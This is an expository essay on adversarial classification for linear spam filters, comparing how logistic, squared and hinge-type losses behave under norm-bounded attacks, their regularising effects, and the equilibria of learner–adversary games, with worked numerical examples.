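# Choosing surrogate losses and norm constraints in adversarial classification

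## What is chosen when a spam filter is trained against an adversary?

Adversarial classification is the study of machine learning classifiers whose inputs an opponent alters to change the result. Email spam is the standard example. When a filter blocks a message, the spammer rewords it and sends it again. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spammers who insert words typical of legitimate mail, break up suspicious words with punctuation, and switch to new tricks once filters catch the old ones.

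That paper also introduced the view of spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs. In its experiment on mail from a linguistics list, an ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 well-chosen words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while a filter built to anticipate the additions missed 93. The last figure assumes that the filter's designer knows the spammer's costs exactly, which Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, consider unrealistic in security work.

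### From words to a score

Most of the exact theory concerns linear classifiers. This is less of a restriction than it sounds, since, as Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, point out, many spam filters are naive Bayes models, which are linear. A linear filter first turns a message into a feature vector x, a list of numbers such as the count of each word in a fixed vocabulary. It has one weight for each word, and the message's score is z = w·x, the sum of every count times its weight. A positive score means spam. (A filter with a threshold other than zero fits the same form: add a feature that always equals 1 and let its weight carry the threshold.)

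Suppose the vocabulary is "free", "offer" and "meeting", with weights w = (2, 1, −2). A message that contains "free" and "offer" once each has word counts x = (1, 1, 0) and a score of 3, so the filter blocks it. The spammer adds the word "meeting", and the score drops to 1. He then changes "offer" to "o.f.f.e.r", which the filter does not recognise, and the score drops to 0. He adds "meeting" a second time, which lowers the score to −2, and the filter lets the message through.

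Each message also has a true label y, which is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The margin is m = yz, the label times the score, and it is positive when the classification is right. For spam, the margin equals the score, so the spammer's edits lowered the margin from 3 to −2. For legitimate mail, the margin is the negative of the score, so a score of −2 gives a margin of 2. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a misclassified message and 0 otherwise, and its average over all messages is the error rate. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) counts a margin of exactly zero as an error, while *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) does not.

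### Why the filter trains on a different loss

The operator of a spam filter wants to reduce its error rate, but minimising that rate directly is usually impractical. The 0–1 loss, which counts errors, is a step function of the margin. A small change in the weights typically moves no message across the step, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and provides no direction for adjusting the weights.

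A better search algorithm would not get around this in general. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that correctly labels slightly more than half of a set of examples, even when a rule as simple as "contains 'free' and 'offer' but not 'meeting'" fits nearly all of them. Giving every message the more common label already gets at least half right. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

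Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, an easier function of the margin that takes the place of the 0–1 loss. The usual surrogates are convex: the straight line between any two points on the graph never runs below the graph. As Bartlett and colleagues explain, the score is linear in the weights, so a convex function of the margin gives an average loss that is convex in the weights. Such a function has no false bottoms in which a descent method could get stuck. Three surrogates matter most here:

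- logistic loss: log(1 + exp(−m)), with derivative −1/(1 + exp(m))
- squared loss: (1 − m)², with derivative −2(1 − m)
- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − m), with derivative −1 below margin 1 and 0 above it

The table gives their values, with the derivatives in brackets, at the four margins through which the spammer's message passed.

| Margin | 0–1 loss | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
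| −2 | 1 | 2.127 (−0.881) | 9 (−6) | 3 (−1) |
| 0 | 1 if zero counts as an error | 0.693 (−0.500) | 1 (−2) | 1 (−1) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.313 (−0.269) | 0 (0) | 0 (kink, no derivative) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.049 (−0.047) | 4 (4) | 0 (0) |

The logistic loss comes from a probability model. *Supervised Classification* (Loog, 2017) describes logistic regression as assuming that the log-odds of spam are linear in the features, which here means they equal the score. The probability of the true label is then 1/(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin, and the logistic loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but ever more slowly. At margin 0 it is 0.693, which is below the 0–1 loss, so it has to be divided by log 2 to give a surrogate that is never below the 0–1 loss.

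The squared loss is ordinary least squares applied to labels. Because y² = 1, the squared distance between label and score is (y − z)² = (1 − yz)² = (1 − m)². As the last row of the table shows, a correctly classified message at margin 3 has a squared loss of 4, while a message exactly on the boundary has a loss of only 1. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) defines margin-based surrogates as functions that never increase with the margin, which excludes the squared loss because it increases at margins above 1.

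With any of these replacements, a low surrogate loss need not mean few errors. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) gives a construction that works with a single feature. With illustrative numbers, 45% of the examples are at x = 0.01 with label +1 and 45% are at x = −0.01 with label −1. Of the remaining 10%, half are at x = −1 with label +1 and half are at x = 1 with label −1. Any positive weight w is right on 90% of the data. If φ is the surrogate, the average loss is 0.9φ(0.01w) + 0.1φ(−w), and its slope at w = 0 is (0.009 − 0.1)φ′(0) = −0.091φ′(0). The table shows that φ′(0) is negative for all three losses, so this slope is positive, and the minimum lies at a negative weight (about −0.91 for the squared loss). That classifier is wrong on 90% of the data, because the few examples far out on the wrong side affect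 the average loss more than the many close to the boundary.

When nobody tampers with the data, the choice of surrogate can matter very little. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) compared six surrogates, including the three above, on a distribution estimation problem and found that they performed on par. The choice matters more against a spammer, who moves margins on purpose, because the losses differ most at margins far from 1.

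### Norms, budgets and penalties

The spammer changes the feature vector x by δ, so the filter receives x + δ. Limiting the size of this change requires a measure of the length of δ, called a norm. The three common norms are the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the entries; the ℓ2 norm, which is the usual Euclidean length; and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry. The edits in the example add up to δ = (0, −1, 2), which has ℓ1 norm 3, ℓ2 norm √5 ≈ 2.24 and ℓ∞ norm 2. A norm ball is the set of all vectors whose length is at most a given radius. The spammer's δ must lie in a norm ball whose radius, ε, is called the perturbation budget.

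How much can a spammer with a given budget move the score? The change in the score is w·δ. The largest value of w·δ over perturbations of length 1 is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, and with budget ε the largest value is ε‖w‖*. Since the ball is symmetric, the spammer can lower the score by exactly as much as he could raise it. With w = (2, 1, −2) and ε = 1:

- In the ℓ∞ ball he may change every count by 1. He removes "free", removes "offer" and adds "meeting", and the score falls by 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, the ℓ1 norm of w.
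- In the ℓ2 ball the best direction is straight against the weights, δ = −w/3, and the score falls by 9/3 = 3, the ℓ2 norm of w. (The entries of this δ are fractions, which make sense for word frequencies but hardly for counts.)
- In the ℓ1 ball he does best to spend everything on one word with the largest weight. Adding "meeting" once lowers the score by 2, the ℓ∞ norm of w.

The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The same filter and nominal budget give a drop of 5 under ℓ∞, 3 under ℓ2 and 2 under ℓ1, so a budget is meaningful only when the norm is specified.

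A norm ball allows any edit within a fixed distance of the original message and forbids the rest. A penalty instead allows every edit but counts it against the spammer's objective. Lowd and Meek use a weighted ℓ1 penalty, which adds up the changes to each feature of the spammer's ideal sales pitch and gives more weight to removing the product's name than to removing most other words. Brückner and colleagues use half the squared ℓ2 distance between the old and new feature vectors. Models can also combine a constraint with a penalty. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer let the spammer change each entry of a spam message by at most half its value, forbid any change to legitimate mail, and add an ℓ2 penalty.

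When the filter's weights grow, a spammer under a penalty makes larger edits, while one under a hard limit does not. Suppose both want the lowest score they can get, but one is limited to edits of ℓ2 length 1 and the other has a penalty of (ρ/2)‖δ‖² added to the score. The penalized spammer's best edit is δ = −w/ρ, which lowers the filter's score by ‖w‖²/ρ. With ρ = 3 and the weights above, both spammers make an edit of length 1 and lower the score by 3. If the learner now doubles every weight, the spammer with the hard limit still makes an edit of length 1 and lowers the score by 6, while the penalized spammer makes an edit of length 2 and lowers it by 12.

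The learner can also limit the weights w, using the same kinds of norms that limit the spammer's perturbation δ. The limit on δ is an assumption about spammers and can be false, while the limit on w is the learner's own choice. It can be a hard limit (the weights must stay in a ball) or a penalty such as half the squared ℓ2 norm. One reason to limit the weights is that the logistic loss may otherwise have no minimum. If some filter classifies all the training messages correctly, scaling up its weights increases every margin without changing any classification, so the loss approaches zero but never reaches it. The squared loss does not have this problem, because it rises again past margin 1. The other reason is that the spammer can move the score by up to ε‖w‖*, so the learner can reduce the spammer's influence by keeping the dual norm of the weights small. *On the Geometry of Regularization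 in Adversarial Training* (2024) finds that the best penalty on the weights often uses the dual of the perturbation norm.

### The two players

In the game, a learner picks the filter's weights and a data generator picks the altered inputs. Brückner and colleagues let the data generator stand for all senders, honest and dishonest. Leaving aside the factors that make some messages count more than others, the learner in their logistic model minimizes the sum of log(1 + exp(−yz)) over the altered messages plus a penalty on the weights. The data generator minimizes the sum of log(1 + exp(z)) over the same messages plus a penalty on the edits. The second formula omits the label y because any sender loses when the filter blocks a message, whether or not it is spam.

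In a zero-sum game, one player's cost is exactly the other's gain, so the sensible strategy for the learner is minimax, which means choosing the weights whose worst case is least bad. The costs just described are not zero-sum, and this changes which messages the spammer gains most from altering. A zero-sum spammer wants to raise the learner's logistic loss. For a spam message, that loss grows by 0.881 per unit of score removed at score −2 but by only 0.047 at score 3, so he gains most from altering messages that already get through. A spammer with the cost log(1 + exp(z)) gains 0.119 per unit at score −2 and 0.953 at score 3, so he gains most from altering messages that are being blocked. These incentives are much closer to those of someone who wants to sell something. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, accordingly call the minimax assumption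 overly pessimistic in such applications.

What counts as a good move also depends on who moves when. If both players commit at the same time, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. The equilibrium is pure if neither player randomises and mixed if at least one does. A pure equilibrium may not exist. Imagine a filter that can look for "free" or for "fr3e" but not both, and a spammer who must use one of the two spellings: whichever pair of choices they make, one of them wants to switch, and the only equilibrium has each tossing a fair coin. Something similar happened when Dalvi and colleagues let filter and spammer take turns over many rounds. The words that the spammer borrowed from honest mail became signs of spam, he dropped them, they became signs of honest mail again, and the filter's results alternated between two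 values. (This does not prove that their game lacks an equilibrium, only that taking turns need not find one.)

There can also be several equilibria, and if each player acts on a different one, the result may be arbitrarily bad for both. Researchers therefore look for conditions on the losses and penalties that guarantee exactly one equilibrium.

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits first and the follower sees that choice and responds. Brückner and Scheffer make the learner the leader, so it picks the weights that minimise its own loss, given that the spammer will respond with whatever edits suit him best. Email providers do not publish their filters, so it is an exaggeration to assume that the spammer knows the filter fully, but perhaps not a great one. Lowd and Meek proved that a spammer who can only send test messages to a linear filter and see which get through can, with a manageable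 number of them, find a passing message that needs little more change than the minimum (at most twice as much when features merely record whether a word is present and every change counts equally). When the learner leads and the game is zero-sum with a hard limit on edits, the learner must minimise the loss on the worst permitted version of each message. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* that this problem is still convex for linear models.

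The designer of a spam filter chooses the training loss, the perturbation set (or penalty) that represents how freely the spammer can edit messages, and the set of allowed weights. The designer does not choose what the spammer wants or what he can see, and can only estimate them.

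## How does a norm-bounded attack change each loss?

Suppose the adversary may move each input x by any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The ball of permitted edits has one dimension for each word in the filter. For a linear classifier, the loss depends on x only through the margin, so the learner can find the largest loss the adversary can cause by searching over a single number, the margin, instead of the whole ball.

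### From a ball to an interval

After the edit, the margin is y w·(x + δ) = m + y w·δ. Like the score, the margin can move by up to r = ε‖w‖* in either direction, where r is the reach of the attack. Smaller edits give every value in between, so the adversary can give the message any margin from m − r to m + r. The worst-case loss is the largest value of the surrogate on that interval.

A convex loss is largest at one of the two ends of the interval of margins. Every margin inside the interval is a weighted average of the ends, so by convexity the loss there is at most the same weighted average of the losses at the ends, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove this for general convex losses and any norm in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*.

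The logistic loss falls as the margin grows, so its worst case is always at the lower end:

worst-case logistic loss = log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖*))

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derived this for the ℓ∞ ball, where ‖w‖* is the ℓ1 norm. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that the same step works for any decreasing convex loss. For example, the hinge loss becomes max(0, 1 − m + ε‖w‖*).

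The squared loss measures the distance between the margin and 1, so its worst case is at whichever end lies farther from 1. For m below 1 that is the lower end, at distance 1 − m + r. For m above 1 it is the upper end, at distance m − 1 + r. One formula covers both:

worst-case squared loss = (|1 − m| + ε‖w‖*)²

(If a constant feature carries the filter's threshold, its weight should stay out of ‖w‖*, since no spammer can edit it.)

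An ℓ∞ attack can easily reduce the margin below zero when there are many features, because the change to each feature adds to the reduction. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. Changing every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, against the sign of its weight raised the error rate to 99%.

### An attack in the wrong direction

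Suppose a spam filter uses two words, "free" with weight 2 and "meeting" with weight −1, and a spam message contains "free" 1.5 times per hundred words and "meeting" 0.5 times. Then w = (2, −1), x = (1.5, 0.5), y = +1, and the margin is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the adversary can shift the margin by up to 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5 in either direction, to any value from 1 to 4.

To get past the filter, the spammer uses "free" less and "meeting" more, which gives x = (1, 1) and a margin of 1. The opposite edit gives x = (2, 0) and a margin of 4, because the message now has more of the suspicious word and none of the innocent one. The table shows both edits at this budget and at a budget of 1.

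| Edit | Margin | Logistic loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.079 | 2.25 |
| Evasion, ε = 0.5 | 1 | 0.313 | 0 |
| Opposite, ε = 0.5 | 4 | 0.018 | 9 |
| Evasion, ε = 1 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 2.25 |
| Opposite, ε = 1 | 5.5 | 0.004 | 20.25 |

Under the logistic loss, the worst edit, meaning the one that raises the loss most, is the edit a spammer would make. It raises the loss from 0.079 to 0.313. Under the squared loss, the worst edit makes the message more obviously spam and raises the loss from 2.25 to 9, while the spammer's edit lowers it to 0. With a larger budget of 1, the spammer gets the message past the filter, but the squared loss is 2.25, the same as before the edit.

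When a message's margin m starts above 1, evasion lowers the squared loss as long as the reach is below 2(m − 1). If the margin is above 2, the spammer can cross the boundary and still reduce the loss. Such margins are not unusual, because least squares fits scores to the labels from both sides and overshoots some of them.

The formula comes from regression, where this behaviour is correct because a prediction that is too high is as wrong as one that is too low. In classification, a score far on the correct side of the boundary is not an error, but the squared loss still penalises it. The worst-case squared loss is at least 1 for every message that the adversary can get misclassified, so its average is never below the error rate under attack. This bound is loose, because messages that the adversary cannot get misclassified can dominate the average.

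One repair is to keep the squared loss but assume that every attack lowers the margin. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) analyses a shifted squared loss of this kind, (1 − m + β)², where β is the shift. If β is the full reach ε‖w‖*, however, the loss is no longer convex in the weights. For the message above and ε = 0.5, the weights (2, 0.5) give a loss of 1 and (2, −0.5) give 0.25, but their midpoint, (2, 0), gives 1, which is more than the average of 0.625. The true worst-case loss is convex because it is the maximum of convex functions of w.

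### What the learner does in response

To train against the worst case, the learner needs the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) applies Danskin's theorem to linear scores. By this theorem, the learner can compute the gradient by finding the worst input, holding it fixed, and differentiating the loss there. For a margin loss, the gradient is the slope of the loss at the altered margin, times the label, times the altered input.

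In the example with ε = 0.5, the logistic loss has slope −0.269 at margin 1, and the altered input is (1, 1), so the gradient is (−0.269, −0.269). A step of gradient descent raises both weights equally, which makes "free" stronger evidence of spam and "meeting" less useful as padding. The squared loss has slope 6 at margin 4, and its worst input is (2, 0), so the gradient is (12, 0). A step lowers the weight of "free" and leaves that of "meeting" unchanged, which is a poor response to a spammer who pads messages.

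The two losses also differ in the size of their steps. The slope of the logistic loss always lies between −1 and 0, so no message can contribute a gradient longer than its own altered feature vector. The slope of the worst-case squared loss has size 2(|1 − m| + r), which grows without limit as the residual |1 − m| or the reach r increases. If a mislabelled message has a margin of −10 and the reach is 1.5, the logistic slope is practically −1 and the squared slope is −25.

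Both losses also penalize large weights, because the reach is proportional to ‖w‖*. The logistic loss rises with reach at a rate of 1/(1 + exp(m − r)), which is 0.269 when the altered margin is 1 but only 0.007 when it is 5. Goodfellow and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary ℓ1 penalty on the weights, which does not shrink as the filter becomes more confident. They add that the attack's penalty may not fade if the model is too simple to reach good margins, in which case training against the attack only worsens the fit.

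A message's margin equals ‖w‖₂d, where d is its distance from the decision boundary (negative on the wrong side). An attack limited to an ℓ2 ball of radius ε can reduce the margin to ‖w‖₂(d − ε). *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes the attack as translating the data towards the wrong side, and a penalty on the weights as rescaling the loss. It favours the penalty, arguing that the translation is useful only for small ε.

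The attack may put no limit on the weights. If some filter keeps every altered margin m − ε‖w‖* positive, the learner can always lower the logistic loss by scaling up the weights, as it can without an attack, because the margin and the reach grow by the same factor. For gradient descent in this situation with an ℓ∞ budget, Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove that the weights keep growing at least logarithmically in the number of steps, while their direction converges to the one that maximizes the smallest altered margin relative to the weights' ℓ2 norm.

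This direction can differ from the one that training on clean data finds. In one of their examples, two messages with label +1 have features (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and the budget is 0.25. On clean data, the direction that maximizes the smallest margin is (2, 1). Under attack it is (1, 0), because the adversary can reduce the first message's second feature to zero, so a positive weight on that feature adds nothing to the smallest margin. Training can also be very slow. For any budget and any number of steps, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss after that many steps is still a fixed amount above its lower limit.

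### The squared loss as a regulariser

The charge for large weights takes a different form under the squared loss. Multiplying out the square and averaging over the messages gives three terms:

average of (1 − m)² + 2ε‖w‖* × average of |1 − m| + ε²‖w‖*²

The first term is the ordinary squared loss. The second is a penalty on the norm of the weights, whose strength depends on how badly the filter fits. The third is a penalty on the squared norm. For the single message above, with ε = 0.5, the terms are 2.25, 4.5 and 2.25, which add up to 9. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (Xie and Huo, 2024) uses this expansion for the ℓ∞ ball and notes that the third term becomes negligible when ε is small.

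Two standard regression methods resemble this. The lasso adds a multiple of the ℓ1 norm of the weights to the squared loss, which typically sets many weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the squared ℓ2 norm, which shrinks the weights without setting any to zero. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues compared both methods with adversarial training on records of 442 diabetes patients, using ten measurements to predict how the disease progressed. As they varied the budget of an ℓ∞ attack, the weights followed almost the same paths as under the lasso, and weights became zero in the same way. With an ℓ2 attack, the paths resembled those of ridge regression, except that a large enough budget made all the weights exactly zero.

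Adversarial training provably has the same solutions as the lasso (or ridge regression, for ℓ2) when the outcomes are never negative, the features have mean zero and the weights are small enough. There is no formula for converting the attack budget into the penalty's strength. Labels of −1 and +1 violate the condition on outcomes. An approximate version drops that condition but assumes that the features are distributed symmetrically around zero. Word counts are usually far from symmetric, because most words are missing from most messages. The lasso is therefore a useful but inexact guide to what the attack does to a spam filter.

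#### When all the weights vanish

Near w = 0, every margin is close to 0, so the worst-case squared loss of a message is (1 − m + r)², or roughly 1 − 2m + 2r. Let g be the average of yx over the training messages. The average loss is then about 1 − 2w·g + 2ε‖w‖*. In the best direction, w·g equals ‖g‖ times ‖w‖*, so moving away from zero helps only if ‖g‖ is greater than ε. Because the problem is convex, a large step cannot help when no small step does. All the weights therefore vanish as soon as

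ε ≥ ‖g‖

where the norm is the one that limits the perturbations. This is the form that a more general threshold of Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues takes for labels of −1 and +1.

With equally many spam and legitimate messages, g is half the difference between the average spam message and the average legitimate one, so the threshold is the budget at which the adversary can move both averages to the same point. The calculation uses only the slope of the loss at margin 0, so the logistic and hinge losses have the same threshold as the squared loss.

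Small budgets may not shrink the weights at all. Suppose there are more words than training messages, and some filter gives every message a margin of exactly 1. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues show that for every budget up to a positive threshold, the worst-case squared loss selects the filter with the smallest ‖w‖* among those that fit this perfectly. The lasso and ridge regression approach a perfect fit only as their penalty goes to zero. This difference comes from the absolute value in the second term of the expansion. At margin 1, a small deviation in either direction increases the loss in proportion to the deviation, and the reduction from slightly smaller weights may not offset that increase.

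Both effects appear in a training set containing the spam message x = (1.5, 0.5) from before and a legitimate message x = (0.5, 1.5). The messages mirror each other, so it is enough to consider weights of the form (a, −a). Both margins are then a, and an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε can change each by up to 2aε. The worst-case squared loss is (|1 − a| + 2aε)², which is minimized at a = 1 for any budget below 0.5 and at a = 0 for any budget above it. By contrast, a lasso penalty of strength λ would give a = 1 − λ, which declines gradually as λ increases. The worst-case logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−a(1 − 2ε))), so minimizing it makes a grow without limit if the budget is below 0.5 and gives a = 0 if the budget is above it.

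#### A penalty that adjusts to the noise

The strength of the second term depends on the average residual, so the penalty grows when noisier data produce larger residuals. With the lasso, by contrast, one has to know how noisy the outcomes are to choose a penalty that guarantees a bound on the prediction error. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues prove a guarantee for ℓ∞ adversarial regression with a budget that does not depend on the noise level. The budget is proportional to √(log p / n), where p is the number of features and n the number of examples, and the bound on the mean squared prediction error shrinks at the same rate. Xie and Huo improve the rate to s log p / n when only s of the true weights are nonzero and the features are not too strongly correlated, and no method can improve on that rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

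Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, show that a whole family of methods keeps these error rates and the independence from the noise level. In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary has the same budget for every example. In this family, the adversary can move budget between examples, subject to a limit on an average of the budgets. Limiting the root mean square gives the square-root lasso, an older method that statisticians designed to avoid estimating the noise. With labels of −1 and +1, the paper's formula for the budget at which all weights become zero also reduces to ‖g‖ for every member of the family.

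In their 2024 paper on algorithms, Ribeiro and colleagues used the noise-free rule to set the budget by simulation. They replaced the outcomes with random noise and chose a budget large enough to make all the weights zero in 95% of the draws. On genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, this default reached an R² of 0.35, against 0.38 for a lasso tuned by cross-validation (R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the mean). They also attacked the test data of seven regression problems with a budget of 0.2. The adversarially trained models did better on all seven, with the smallest gap on diamond prices (an R² of 0.64 against 0.61) and the largest on abalone ages (0.18 against −0.37).

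These results concern regression, and their budget is a tuning parameter that shrinks as the training set grows, because there is less noise to guard against. Collecting more mail does not reduce how much a spammer can edit a message, so a budget that is ideal for regularisation may be far too small to represent what the spammer can do.

Sabelli's analysis of the adaptive penalty follows stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each new example, on the worst-case squared loss with an ℓ2 budget and normally distributed features. Up to constant factors, the risk evolves as in ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty and a learning rate that both change during training. If training converges, it reaches the solution of a ridge regression. Unlike in ordinary least squares, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimum, even without noise.

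### Removing the penalty for large margins

The wrong-direction attack exists only because the squared loss rises again above margin 1. The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m)², removes that part. It equals the squared loss below margin 1 and is zero above it, so it never increases with the margin, and its worst case is at the lower end of the interval:

worst-case squared hinge loss = max(0, 1 − m + ε‖w‖*)²

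For the message with margin 2.5, a budget of 0.5 leaves the squared hinge loss at zero, since the spammer can only bring the margin down to 1. A budget of 1 lets the spammer get the message through and raises the loss to 2.25. Unlike the shifted squared loss, the squared hinge loss under attack is convex in the weights, because it squares only the positive part of 1 − m + ε‖w‖*.

The attack has the same direction for the squared hinge as for the logistic loss, and neither loss penalizes confident, correct classifications. Below margin 1, the squared hinge has the same slope as the squared loss, −2(1 − m), which steepens as the margin falls. It is therefore just as sensitive to mislabelled messages as the squared loss, and both have a slope of −25 at margin −10 with a reach of 1.5.

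The squared hinge loss also loses most of the regularising effect. Once every altered margin is at least 1, the loss is zero and no longer penalises the size of the weights. In the example with two messages, the worst-case squared hinge loss is max(0, 1 − a(1 − 2ε))². With a budget of ε = 0.25, it reaches zero at a = 2, where the attack can reduce the margins only from 2 to 1. The worst-case squared loss is smallest at a = 1, where the attack can reduce the margins to 0.5. The worst-case squared hinge loss is also zero for every a above 2, so it has a minimum, unlike the logistic loss, but a penalty on the weights is needed to single out one filter.

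Theory and software for adversarial training often assume a loss that never increases with the margin. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* makes this assumption throughout, which allows the squared hinge but excludes the plain squared loss. Ribeiro and colleagues also make it for their classification algorithms, where they focus on the logistic loss and name the squared hinge as an alternative. Because ‖w‖* has kinks that slow gradient descent, they treat the reach as a separate variable t, minimise the average loss at m − t, and require t ≥ ε‖w‖*. Increasing t can never reduce a loss of this kind, so the minimum is unchanged, but the function is now smooth and the kinks appear only in the constraint. After k steps, the guaranteed distance from the minimum is proportional to 1/k, compared with 1/√k for gradient descent on the original problem.

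## What equilibrium does each loss give in a game with one message?

The worst-case formulas suit a game in which the learner commits to a filter first and the adversary then attacks it. If both choose at the same time, the relevant solution is a Nash equilibrium. A game with one message and one weight is small enough to solve completely. The solutions below follow from the definitions of the losses and of an equilibrium.

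The message has a single feature, x = 1, and the label +1. The learner picks a weight w, and the adversary picks an edit δ between −ε and ε, with ε below 1. The margin is w(1 + δ). The game is zero-sum. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a zero-sum game of this kind, played over classification errors, as the starting point for many robust training methods.

Because 1 + δ is always positive, every positive weight classifies the message correctly whatever the adversary does. All positive weights therefore have the same 0–1 loss, and any preference among them comes from the surrogate.

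### Logistic loss: a pure equilibrium, if the weight has a limit

For every edit, a larger w gives a larger margin and a lower logistic loss, so the learner has no best weight and the game has no equilibrium.

Now suppose that |w| can be at most B. The weight w = B is best against every edit, and the adversary's best reply to a positive weight is δ = −ε. This pair is a pure equilibrium, and it is the only equilibrium, because the learner never has a reason to play anything but B. With B = 5 and ε = 0.2, the margin is 5 × 0.8 = 4 and the loss is log(1 + exp(−4)) ≈ 0.018. With B = 10 the loss would be about 0.0003, although the filter would classify the message no better. (A penalty on w², instead of a limit, also produces a pure equilibrium at a finite weight.)

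### Squared loss: the adversary has to randomise

A learner who moves first minimises the worst-case squared loss, (|1 − w| + ε|w|)². For w between 0 and 1, the sum inside the brackets is 1 − (1 − ε)w, which falls as w grows. For w above 1, it is (1 + ε)w − 1, which rises as w grows. For negative w, it is more than 1. The best weight is therefore w = 1, with a worst-case loss of ε².

No pure equilibrium exists. If the adversary chooses an edit δ, the learner's best reply is w = 1/(1 + δ), which makes the margin 1 and the loss zero. Any other edit would then give a positive loss, so the adversary gains by switching.

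The adversary can do better by randomising. Against w = 1, the edits −ε and +ε both cause a loss of ε², and anything in between causes less, so the adversary should use only those two. If p is the probability of +ε, the learner's expected loss is

p(1 − w(1 + ε))² + (1 − p)(1 − w(1 − ε))²

At w = 1, the slope of the expected loss is 2ε[p(1 + ε) − (1 − p)(1 − ε)], which is zero when p = (1 − ε)/2. The expected loss is then ε² + (1 − ε²)(w − 1)², so w = 1 is the learner's only best response, and neither player gains by changing strategy alone. This is the only equilibrium, and only the adversary randomizes.

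For ε = 0.2, the adversary plays +0.2 with probability 0.4 and −0.2 with probability 0.6. The table compares w = 1 with the weights that would be perfect against each edit.

| Weight | Loss at δ = −0.2 | Loss at δ = +0.2 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.833 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

A spammer who behaved like this would make his message look more like spam 40% of the time, because the squared loss penalises large margins. The squared hinge loss does not penalise large margins, so any weight of at least 1/(1 − ε) = 1.25 has zero loss whatever the edit. Any such weight, paired with any edit, is therefore a pure equilibrium.

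A tight limit on the weight also makes randomising unnecessary. If B = 1, the learner cannot raise w to exploit the edit −0.2, so the pair w = 1, δ = −0.2 is a pure equilibrium with the same loss of 0.04. If B = 0.9, the pure equilibrium is w = 0.9, δ = −0.2, with a loss of (1 − 0.72)² ≈ 0.078. No pure equilibrium exists for any B above 1, whereas the logistic game has one for every finite B.

If neither player may randomise in the squared-loss game, the loss is 0 when the adversary has to commit to an edit first and 0.04 when the learner has to commit first. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) shows that with finite data, a continuous loss and closed, bounded sets of choices, a mixed equilibrium always exists, and its loss lies between the losses for the two orders of commitment or equals one of them. The paper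 also gives a game with two choices per player in which the equilibrium loss is strictly between them. In the squared-loss game, it equals the higher value, 0.04, because the squared loss is convex in w. Against any edit, the average of several weights does at least as well as picking one of them at random, so the learner gains nothing by randomising.

### Many messages

For decreasing losses such as the logistic, a filter with many words and many messages behaves like the filter with one of each. A theorem of Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan guarantees a pure equilibrium if every player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set, the payoffs are continuous, and each player's payoff is quasi-concave in that player's own choice. A payoff is quasi-concave if, for every level, the choices that give at least that payoff form a convex set.

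The theorem applies if each message has its own adversary. An edit causes at least a given loss when it lowers the margin to a certain level or below. For a linear classifier, the edits that do this fill the part of the norm ball on one side of a hyperplane. That set is convex, so the adversary's payoff is quasi-concave. The learner's condition also holds because the loss is convex in the weights. A pure equilibrium therefore exists when the weights are also limited to a norm ball. Separate adversaries are necessary because a sum of quasi-concave payoffs need not be quasi-concave. Using them does not change the equilibria, because the edit to one message does not affect the loss on another.

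Under the squared loss, edits in either direction can be damaging. The set of sufficiently damaging edits can therefore be two separate pieces, so the theorem does not apply. The adversary's payoff is convex in δ, and its best reply can jump from one end of the range to the other when the weights change slightly. In the game with one message, the best edit is −0.2 at w = 0.99 and +0.2 at w = 1.01.

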